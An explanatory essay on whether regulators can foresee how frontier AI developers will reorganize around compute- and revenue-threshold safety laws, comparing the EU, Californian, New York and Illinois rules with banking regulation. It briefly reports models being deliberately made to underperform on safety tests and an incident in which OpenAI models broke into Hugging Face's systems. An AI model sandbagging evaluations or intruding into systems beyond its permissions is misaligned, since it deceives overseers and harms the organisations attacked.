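# Can AI regulators anticipate how developers will reorganize around safety rules?

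## What regulators would have to foresee, and the AI safety rules in question

AI safety rules are laws that require companies building the most capable AI models to assess severe risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. Complying costs money, so a company has reason to change things the rule doesn't require it to change. In France, for example, several legal duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, and some firms stop growing at 49 to avoid them.

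A strategic response is a change a firm makes to its size, structure, location, products or research because of a rule, beyond what the rule requires. An example is staying at 49 workers when a rule applies at 50. A second-order effect is a consequence of the rule that results from such responses, such as jobs that never appear because firms near the threshold stopped hiring. Avoidance is a strategic response that lawfully escapes a rule's burden while defeating its purpose. Evasion is unlawful, as when a firm keeps its fiftieth worker off the books. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the legal form, category or place where the rules are lighter, as when a company relabels a product or moves a subsidiary abroad. Not all strategic responses are avoidance, since a company that drops a hazardous product because compliance costs too much may be doing just what the legislature hoped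 for.

The French number is a threshold above which extra duties apply. Thresholds make strategic responses unusually easy to see because they can produce bunching, in which many firms sit just below the threshold and there is a gap just above it.

Anticipating a strategic response can mean four things, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

1. Naming the kind of response. Some firms near the threshold will hold down their headcount.
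2. Getting its direction right. Firms might stay small to escape the duties or merge to share the cost of them, so a regulator can list both and still not know whether the average firm will shrink or grow.
3. Getting its size right: how many firms hold back, and how many jobs that costs.
4. Saying which firm will do it, and when.

How much foresight a regulator needs depends on the decision. Someone drafting a rule to close a loophole only has to anticipate the kind of reorganization developers might try. For example, California's legislators counted the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with its own, so a developer cannot get under the state's revenue threshold by splitting in two. Deciding whether a rule is worth its cost requires predicting the direction of developers' response and usually its size. An agency choosing which company to inspect next spring has to predict which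 firm will reorganize and when. The kind of reorganization is also by far the easiest to predict, since a long enough list of possibilities will include whatever happens.

### Why the thresholds count arithmetic

Most thresholds in AI law refer to training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is the car's speed. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws. Developers reach it in months only by running many thousands of chips at once.

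Legislators care about what a model can do, above all whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Nobody can test for that before the model exists. Compute serves as a stand-in because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes on data it has not seen. Larger models trained with more compute and more data make fewer errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. The article adds that compute is also practical to use because it is a number that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can verify afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

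Training compute is a loose proxy for a model's abilities. Errors fall smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Further training on a narrow task can also add abilities for very little extra compute. According to research that the article cites, algorithms for language models improve enough to match a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years.

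Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half. If both trends hold, a growing number of models will exceed a fixed threshold each year, and models below it will be able to do things that used to require crossing it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported the objection that thresholds miss smaller, efficiently trained models with worrying capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the threshold as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, with some way of updating it.

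### The four laws

Four laws in Europe and the United States set the main duties for frontier developers, meaning those with the most capable current models. Two of them are in force in December 2026.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
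| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Transparency reports, published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | As California, with incident reports within 72 hours and ownership disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
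| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | As New York, with a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Much of the EU law concerns particular uses of AI, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts into four levels of risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must supply some documentation, and the heavier duties in the table apply to models with systemic risk. The 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a provider can argue that its model does not pose such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The figure counts all the compute that goes into improving a model before deployment, including compute used to generate artificial training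 data.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, so a developer that moves its head office out of Europe is still subject to them unless it also gives up its European customers.

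California's law came next, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its effective date as 1 January 2026. The statute, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU definition, California's does not mention artificial training data. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

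The EU threshold is a model-based rule because it depends on a property of a single model, while the $500 million test is entity-based because it depends on a property of the company. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both kinds of test. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute), and only they face the civil penalty for failing to publish or report. A developer with a very large model and $400 million in revenue must therefore still publish and report, but risks no such penalty if it doesn't. New York and Illinois wrote their main penalty clauses in the same way. The revenue threshold therefore probably matters more than the compute threshold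 to a company deciding whether to cross one.

A developer that uses a model only inside the company, known as internal deployment, does not have to produce a transparency report for it, because all three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Legislators foresaw part of this gap and required large frontier developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have no equivalent duty.

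New York's law initially differed from California's, but amendments brought the two close together. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the cost test with California's two tiers. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It also requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and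 to file again whenever the model changes owners, which should give the state a record of at least some corporate reorganization.

Illinois borrowed the ownership filing and added an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. According to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and no other American jurisdiction imposes such an audit. More may follow, as California has begun to organize a market of third-party assessors, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects "more required or expected audits".

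The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, finds that all of them center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dunne thinks the states coordinated deliberately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, reasoning that frontier developers will operate in these states anyway.

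Any of these triggers may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can amend the statute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

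### Telling a response from a coincidence

Suppose that in 2027 a developer releases a strong model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, just under the states' threshold. The developer may have been avoiding the rule, but it may also have been short of chips, or its engineers may have found a more efficient method. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several non-legal limits on training runs, including cost, chip supply, the difficulty of running many processors in parallel and a looming shortage of human-written text. The attribution problem is that a developer may do for reasons of cost or technology what a rule would have induced it to do anyway.

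The problem also affects desirable conduct. When California and New York required safety frameworks, both legislatures noted in their findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing them. A framework's publication in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 caused it.

Researchers usually judge whether a rule caused a change by comparing firms the rule covers with firms it does not, or the same firms before and after. For the French threshold, they have thousands of firms to compare. There are few frontier AI developers, and the three state laws share their triggers and cover much the same companies, so one state makes a poor control group for another. Before-and-after comparisons are difficult because the rules take effect slowly. More than a year separates the signing of New York's law from its effective date, and a company could have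 adjusted at any point in between, while the technology was also changing.

The most persuasive evidence that developers are responding to a rule is behaviour that changes at the rule's legal boundary when cost and technology give no reason for it to. For example, if a company sells a model in the United States but withholds it in Europe, law is a likely cause, because a chip shortage would affect both markets. The law in question may be privacy or competition law rather than the AI Act, however. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a company that wants a rule repealed has a motive to blame it. The absence of a response is also hard to interpret. If efficient training had already kept a developer well below 10²⁶ FLOP, its behaviour so far doesn't show what it would do once its next model needed more.

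## The view that developers' responses can be listed in advance

Some researchers believe that drafters can work out most ways of avoiding a rule before it applies, largely by reading the rule. A company that wants a lighter burden has few lawful options, which are to arrange its business so that the law doesn't cover it, qualify for an exemption, or move into a category with fewer duties. Legislators have to write down where each boundary lies and what duties apply on either side, so anyone who can estimate the cost of those duties can see which boundaries a company would like to cross.

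In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) applied red teaming to the EU AI Act. In computer security, red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The paper draws on the security writer Bruce Schneier, who compares loopholes in legal codes to vulnerabilities in software, and cites Neil Chilson, who applied the idea to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A security tester can recommend a repair without knowing which hacker will attack, or when. If law works the same way, drafters need only name the kind of response developers might make.

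Developers have an incentive to look for loopholes that are legal and cheaper than compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. Breaking the law may cost even more, since the Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues list a developer's response only if it meets three conditions. It must comply with the letter of the law, because otherwise it would be evasion. It must run against the law's purpose, so publishing a model openly for the reasons legislators had in mind does not count. And it must be economically rational, for example because it costs less than compliance. They call such responses "avoision", a word for behaviour near the line between avoidance and evasion, and sort them into three tiers.

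A company gains most by staying outside the AI Act's scope, since then none of the duties apply. The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose models that have some link to the EU market. A company might therefore present its product as something other than AI, or loosen the product's link to Europe while still earning money there. For instance, it could have a person approve whatever the software recommends and argue that the system has no autonomy. Yew and colleagues object that people tend to over-rely on advice from AI, so the risk would remain. As a precedent for this kind of avoidance, they cite seed producers who, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutation-causing chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover.

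In the next tier of responses, developers use the Act's exemptions. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and it relaxes some duties for open-source ones. Companies might release a model under a licence that looks open but gives outsiders little they can use, or label commercial development as research. Japan did something similar with whaling, killing about 330 whales a year under the International Whaling Commission's exemption for scientific research.

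A company that can't escape the law can still aim for a lighter category, as Chrysler did when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. The AI Act has several sets of categories:

- **Type of product.** AI systems for education fall in the high-risk class, which carries heavier duties than general-purpose models do. A company selling to schools therefore has a reason to describe its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.
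- **Level of risk.** A developer might keep a model under 10²⁵ FLOP, or publish results only from tests on which it looks unremarkable.
- **Role.** Most duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that puts its name on the product, so companies gain by leaving that role to someone else. Under EU privacy law, Microsoft argued that informing students about their data was the job of their school.

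Yew and colleagues include one response in their taxonomy that may not meet the requirement of lawfulness, in which a developer deliberately makes a model underperform on tests. They compare this to the devices Volkswagen installed to lower its cars' emissions during inspections. Volkswagen's conduct was a crime, so a regulator might well treat the AI version as evasion.

Yew and colleagues propose a different remedy for each tier. For scope, they want lawmakers to state that adding a human or a layer of ordinary software doesn't take a system outside the Act. For exemptions, they recommend technical standards that define how a developer must release a model for it to count as open source. For categories, they suggest that independent assessors, rather than the companies themselves, should judge risk.

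### Loopholes in counting compute

Two other papers from 2025 took a similar approach to compute thresholds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warned that several common techniques make a model more capable while adding little to its official count of training compute. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected data. They can reuse an existing model to train a new one, as in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They can also expand an existing model into a bigger one, or use more compute at inference, when the model is answering questions. These are all ordinary engineering techniques, so a developer may use them without thinking about the law.

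Pistillo and Villalobos proposed an adjustment for each. A regulator could, for example, assume that reusing a model saved up to ten times the compute and raise the official count to match. For fine-tuning, they proposed a cutoff because counting all of it would be impractical. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million at the time, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

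They set the cutoff at the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model. In the scaling law they used, a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to be about 2% to be distinguishable from chance with 95% confidence. Reducing error by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%. They were considering an American executive order, since revoked, that didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, as California's SB 53 does.

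Accounting choices can also hide compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost under $6 million to develop. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of a stronger model that V3 had learned from. A developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could use the same narrow accounting, though DeepSeek wasn't doing so. Their main remedy is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded attempts, and to require an itemized report that outsiders can audit. They would also set separate triggers for cost and compute, since a developer can trade one for the other by buying human-written data instead of generating it by machine. They define "developer" to include formal partners, so that two companies can't split a project and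 each stay under the threshold.

Casper and colleagues also looked for second-order effects of their own proposal. If safety testing counted toward the total, a developer near the threshold could get under it by testing less. They would therefore exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, provided the developer justifies the exemption in its report.

### What European drafters anticipated

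The EU's legislators planned for at least one kind of regulatory arbitrage. The AI Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, describes a European company that hires a foreign contractor to run a high-risk AI system. The company could send its data abroad and get the results back without anyone selling or using the system in the EU. "To prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", the legislators extended the Act to foreign companies whose systems produce output intended for use in the EU. Article 2, which ETO AGORA reproduces, makes this rule binding.

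Yew and colleagues think the clause may still leave room for avoidance. If a person outside Europe reads the AI's output and then makes a decision that affects Europeans, a company could argue that only the human decision reached Europe. No court had ruled on the point when they wrote.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) closed, or at least narrowed, several more gaps. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They came out on 18 July 2025, less than a month after the conference at which Yew and colleagues presented their taxonomy, and cover some of the same moves:

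- **Relabelling.** The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. A developer therefore can't get a fresh start by giving an updated version a new name.
- **Open-source licences.** Yew and colleagues had complained that the Act never defined a free and open-source licence. The Commission listed restrictions that disqualify one, such as a ban on commercial use or an extra licence for companies with many users.
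- **Supplying a model from abroad.** If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product sold in Europe, the developer still counts as the model's provider. It can avoid this only by clearly excluding the European market, in which case the other company becomes the provider.
- **Modified models.** A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is at 10²⁵.

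The Commission admitted that few modifications were that large and called the one-third criterion "primarily forward-looking". It was trying to anticipate a response that hardly existed yet. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold also leaves most fine-tuning free of provider duties. But Yew and colleagues had predicted that companies using others' AI systems would limit their changes to avoid becoming providers, and the one-third criterion gives companies that modify models an exact limit to stay under.

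The guidelines also leave a gap that both papers on compute had described. A developer that distills a smaller model from a larger one doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. The Commission's broad definition of a model may close part of this gap when the same company makes both, and the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But if the larger model belongs to another company, the official count for the distilled model may be far below what Pistillo and Villalobos would assign it.

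Internal deployment is another move that the Commission only partly foresaw. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) describes a harder case, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a model like OpenAI's.

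### What a list leaves out

The evidence behind the taxonomy is mostly analogy. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little documentation" of companies avoiding the AI Act when they wrote. The whale and seed cases show that such moves are possible, but they were picked because somebody had made the move, so they can't show how often companies facing a similar boundary complied. Some attempts also fail. Several defendants in American patent cases claimed an exemption for experimental use and lost. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to processing on remote servers, and the court refused to dismiss the case.

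The list also gives no probabilities. Regulators are supposed to infer them from developers' incentives, but the size of an incentive is much harder to read from a law than its direction. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at about $100 million. If compliance costs €400,000, it adds around half a percent to that bill, and hardly any developer would redesign a model to save so little. If compliance adds 17%, it costs $17 million, and a redesign might be worth it. Yew and colleagues cite both compliance estimates, neither of which is specific to frontier models. The estimates also exclude losses from delay and from disclosing information to competitors, which may matter more to a frontier developer than paperwork.

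A third weakness is that such lists are incomplete. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies learn to design products around whatever categories a regulator creates, so a rule changes the behaviour it was meant to classify. A list can't include techniques not yet invented, and Pistillo and Villalobos say that theirs doesn't cover all the existing ones. But Paz also names a handful of familiar responses, such as moving an activity to another jurisdiction or passing risk to customers. The broad kinds of avoidance seem to be few, and new techniques mostly add ways of carrying them out.

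The taxonomy's more important omissions are strategic responses other than avoidance, such as leaving the European market or merging with a rival. Yew and colleagues also set aside lobbying and influence over technical standards, although standards are one of their main remedies. If companies can shape the standards, they may be able to weaken that remedy.

Defenders of the view can reply that a drafter needs only a list of possible responses. An anti-avoidance clause does no harm if nobody attempts the move it blocks, so the drafter doesn't need to know how likely that move is. This argument is convincing for clauses that place almost no burden on honest companies, such as California's rule on affiliates' revenue and probably the Commission's list of disqualifying licence terms.

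The reply is weaker where a clause would also cover harmless conduct. A rule that counted all fine-tuning would burden thousands of small developers to stop a move that only a few large ones could afford, so Pistillo and Villalobos had to estimate how much fine-tuning makes a difference. Drafters may also anticipate a move and decide not to block it. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, including models trained with less compute, but the final bill dropped that clause.

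## The view that regulators will always lag behind

Drafters who have listed the loopholes in a rule still have to close them faster than companies find new ones. The economist Edward Kane, who wrote about banking regulation for more than three decades, argued that regulators almost never manage this. If he is right, any list of AI developers' possible responses will go out of date before governments can act on it.

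### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane called his theory the regulatory dialectic, after the philosopher Hegel's idea that institutions change through a series of conflicts, each resolved in a way that starts the next. Kane (2013), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes a cycle with these steps:

1. A regulator makes a rule that limits what firms can do.
2. Firms find lawful ways around the rule and lobby to soften it.
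3. The regulator writes a new rule to cover what firms are now doing.
4. Firms look for ways around the new rule.

Kane expects the cycle to continue indefinitely, with firms moving quickly and regulators slowly. In *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, Kane (2011) adds that new rules come "after a long delay", often in response to a crisis.

Regulators lag partly because firms know more about their own business than regulators do, and partly because officials are reluctant to look for loopholes before they have seen what harm the loopholes do. By then the loopholes may be hard to close. For example, the American government insures bank deposits only up to a limit. A company called Promontory built a network that split large deposits among many banks, so that each piece stayed under the limit and one customer could insure up to $50 million. More than 3,000 financial institutions joined. Kane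 thinks such volume gives a product something like a squatter's right, because officials don't want to ban what so many firms already use.

In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) proposed that bank managers adapt more efficiently than regulatory agencies do. When technology and markets change faster and less predictably, he argued, banks respond sooner and agencies respond later, so regulation falls further behind. Kane offered this as a hypothesis to explain what had happened to American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, and he didn't measure how fast either side adapted.

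A few years later, Kane wrote in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* that a rule keeping firms out of a market works only while getting around it costs more than the extra profit they would make there. Computers and cheaper transactions were lowering the cost of getting around banking rules, so a rule could stop working even if its text stayed the same.

### Deposit-rate caps and money market funds

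Kane developed his theory from cases like Regulation Q, a Federal Reserve rule from the 1930s that capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. The cap mattered little while market rates were low. But in 1974 a bank could pay at most about 5% on an ordinary savings account, while short-term government debt yielded nearly 8%. Rich savers could buy that debt themselves, but the minimum purchase was too large for most small savers.

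Money market funds solved this problem by pooling small savers' money and investing it at market rates. Legally, their customers owned shares in a fund rather than bank deposits, so the cap didn't apply. Cook and Duffield, in *Money Market Mutual Funds*, date the first fund sold to the public to 1972. Only a couple of funds existed before 1974, but by the end of 1975 there were roughly 35, with just under $4 billion in assets.

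Between 1970 and 1973, bank regulators unintentionally helped money market funds by removing the cap on interest rates for large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more. The regulators wanted to help big banks compete for money, and expected little immediate effect on other deposit institutions. But a fund could now collect $1,000 each from a hundred small savers and put the $100,000 into a large bank at an uncapped rate. According to Kane, some of this money would otherwise have gone to smaller banks and savings institutions.

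The bank regulators then sought legal authority to restrain the funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the funds, fought the proposal. Congress instead voted in 1980 to phase out the caps.

The funds outlived the rule that gave rise to them. Hiltgen (2024), in *Charting the Course*, reports that their assets grew from $2.2 trillion to $6.2 trillion over two decades. The funds also went through another round of Kane's cycle. In 2008, investors withdrew large sums from funds that held corporate debt. The SEC adopted new rules in 2014, and they took full effect in October 2016, eight years after the crisis, according to Cochran, Freeman and Clark, lawyers who represented an asset manager in the debate that followed the crisis. By January 2018, according to Money and Banking's *Money Funds*, more than 60 members of the House had sponsored a bill to reverse the rules.

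The 2014 rules exempted funds that hold government debt, and those funds account for the growth that Hiltgen describes. The growth looks like avoidance of the rules, while Hiltgen attributes it to investors moving to government funds in turbulent times because they consider them safe. Both explanations may be true, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why compute thresholds decay

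*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post by the policy analyst Dean Ball on the blog Hyperdimensional, argues that a compute threshold can fail without anyone trying to avoid it. By contrast, someone had to invent money market funds to get around the cap on interest. Ball was later the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours.

Ball compares compute thresholds with the size thresholds in American banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stays under a size threshold gives up growth. Compute costs money, so developers already want to get the same results with less of it, and a threshold only gives them one more reason. Startups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from American chips have the strongest incentive to economize. Ball's examples include an open model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4,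 then about a year old, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Gains in algorithmic efficiency could quickly make a compute threshold obsolete. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies as the first rule with a compute threshold, set it at 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has kept doubling every nine months, it improved by a factor of about 19 in the 38 months to December 2026. By this rough calculation, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order would now take about 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold.

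Ball thinks legislators have two bad options for setting a compute threshold. They can keep raising it as frontier models use more compute, but then the rule covers only the largest companies while smaller ones build equally capable models with less. Or they can leave it unchanged, and it will eventually cover much of the industry. He would stop using compute to decide which models to regulate, and keep it at most for reporting requirements.

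Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as a way to find the most advanced models, which may have dangerous abilities that no earlier model had. Greater efficiency weakens a threshold much less when it is used for this purpose. Ball himself accepts that frontier developers aim for massive scale, so training compute remains a fair guide to which models are at the frontier, even if a fixed threshold becomes a less and less reliable measure of what a model can do.

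The legal research organisation LawAI expects any numerical threshold to become obsolete, and recommends making definitions quick and easy to update. For now, it prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. Updating compute thresholds is more practical than updating banking rules was, because regulators can track the trend in efficiency and schedule revisions around it. Nobody in 1970 could have plotted the growth of money market funds, which didn't exist yet. Regulators may therefore find it easier to anticipate how compute thresholds will become outdated than how developers will deliberately avoid them.

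### Shortages of staff and information

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had 36 employees in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The unit has to assess models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for four kinds of systemic risk, including help with biological attacks and loss of control over a model. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned that the AI Office's resources weren't keeping pace with its work.

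The AI Office also struggled to access some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the Parliament's lead member on AI, Brando Benifei, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes a *New York Times* article from late September that said the AI safety unit had only about 40 people, so few of the new staff seem to have joined it by then.

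Even so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. This is some evidence that regulators aren't helpless, but it doesn't contradict Kane, who thought the slow step was writing new rules.

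How much a small staff matters depends on what the regulator is trying to predict. Three people, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, wrote a taxonomy of loopholes in the AI Act, so a staff of 36 should be plenty for listing what developers might do. Estimating how many developers will do it is harder, because the companies hold the information about their costs and plans. More employees would help only if the regulator could get that information.

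### Companies and governments that change the rules

Forecasters usually treat a rule as fixed when they predict how developers will respond to it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that companies and countries also act strategically to influence the rules themselves. A regulator could correctly predict how developers would respond to a draft rule and still be wrong about what happens, because companies got the draft changed.

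Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, try to escape the rule, or leave the market. If they try to escape the rule, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Some companies may comply while others don't, especially if the government lacks the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes.

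Regulating AI becomes more complicated when several governments do it at once, because they compete for AI investment and companies can play them off against each other. Lancieri and his coauthors think companies sometimes capture a regulator, so that it starts to serve their interests over the public's. They give Ireland's privacy regulator as an example, and say the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in doing the same in the EU.

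If governments tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit them through regulatory arbitrage, but if each government insists on its own rules everywhere, companies may have to build separate products for each country or abandon some markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to set their own rules on the matters they care about most and cooperate selectively on the rest.

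They still offer their model as a way to predict how companies and other countries will respond. The model gives regulators a short list of outcomes to prepare for. But which one occurs depends partly on what other governments do, and an EU regulator has little more insight than anyone else into what the US government will do next.

### Lagging without being surprised

Kane's evidence shows that regulators act late, but not always because they failed to see what was coming. After money market funds appeared, bank regulators recognized the threat and asked for power over them, but were denied it because the SEC objected. A better forecast might have led them to ask sooner, but it wouldn't have removed the SEC's opposition. AI regulators can face the same kind of obstacle. California's Department of Technology may see that a threshold is out of date, but only the legislature can change it.

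Regulators can also know what kind of avoidance to expect without knowing the next move. Kane himself sorts regulatory arbitrage into a few types, such as products that existing law doesn't cover and products designed to fall outside an agency's usual procedures. But he denies that anyone can fully know the possible moves, or their timing, in advance. An official in 1970 could have predicted that savers would leave capped accounts if market rates rose far enough, but would have had trouble predicting that they would move to mutual funds or that the shift would start in earnest in 1974.

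A prediction that avoidance will eventually come in some form is hard to refute. If nobody has avoided a rule yet, Kane can say that the reward isn't large enough yet. His condition about costs and profits makes the theory easier to test, since avoidance should rise and fall with the reward. Money market funds fit this pattern fairly well. They multiplied when market rates rose far above the cap, and their assets stayed between $3 billion and $4 billion for about two years after rates fell back.

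Rules may also be unusually easy to avoid in banking. A bank can create a new product by rewriting a contract, while a developer may need months and a lot of money to train a new frontier model. So I expect Kane's gap to be narrower for rules that require changes to the model itself. It may be just as wide for rules that depend on labels or corporate structure, which a developer's lawyers can change as quickly as a bank's lawyers can.

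### Banks that left a loophole alone

Some firms do not use the loopholes open to them. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) examines one that almost every American bank holding company, the parent company of one or more banks, could use. Regulators require these companies to fund themselves partly with capital that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money. In October 1996 the Federal Reserve allowed them to count trust preferred securities toward this requirement, up to a limit. The parent set up a trust, which sold securities to investors and lent the parent the proceeds. This was in effect borrowing, and the parent could deduct the interest from its taxable income, but the regulator treated the money as capital.

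The timing suggests that regulation was the main reason banks issued these securities. Other companies had issued similar ones since 1993, but banks started only after the Federal Reserve's decision. Bank holding companies with more than $500 million in assets stopped issuing them after a 2010 law ended the favourable treatment of new issues.

Of the 857 companies in the sample, 339, or about 40%, never issued the securities. Boyson and colleagues explain the difference by how much the capital rules constrained each bank. Banks with little capital to spare, and banks whose business was worth less as a going concern, used the loophole more. A bank with a valuable business has more to lose by failing, so it often holds more capital than the law requires and doesn't need the loophole. Excluding the largest banks, which might have counted on a government rescue, did not change the pattern.

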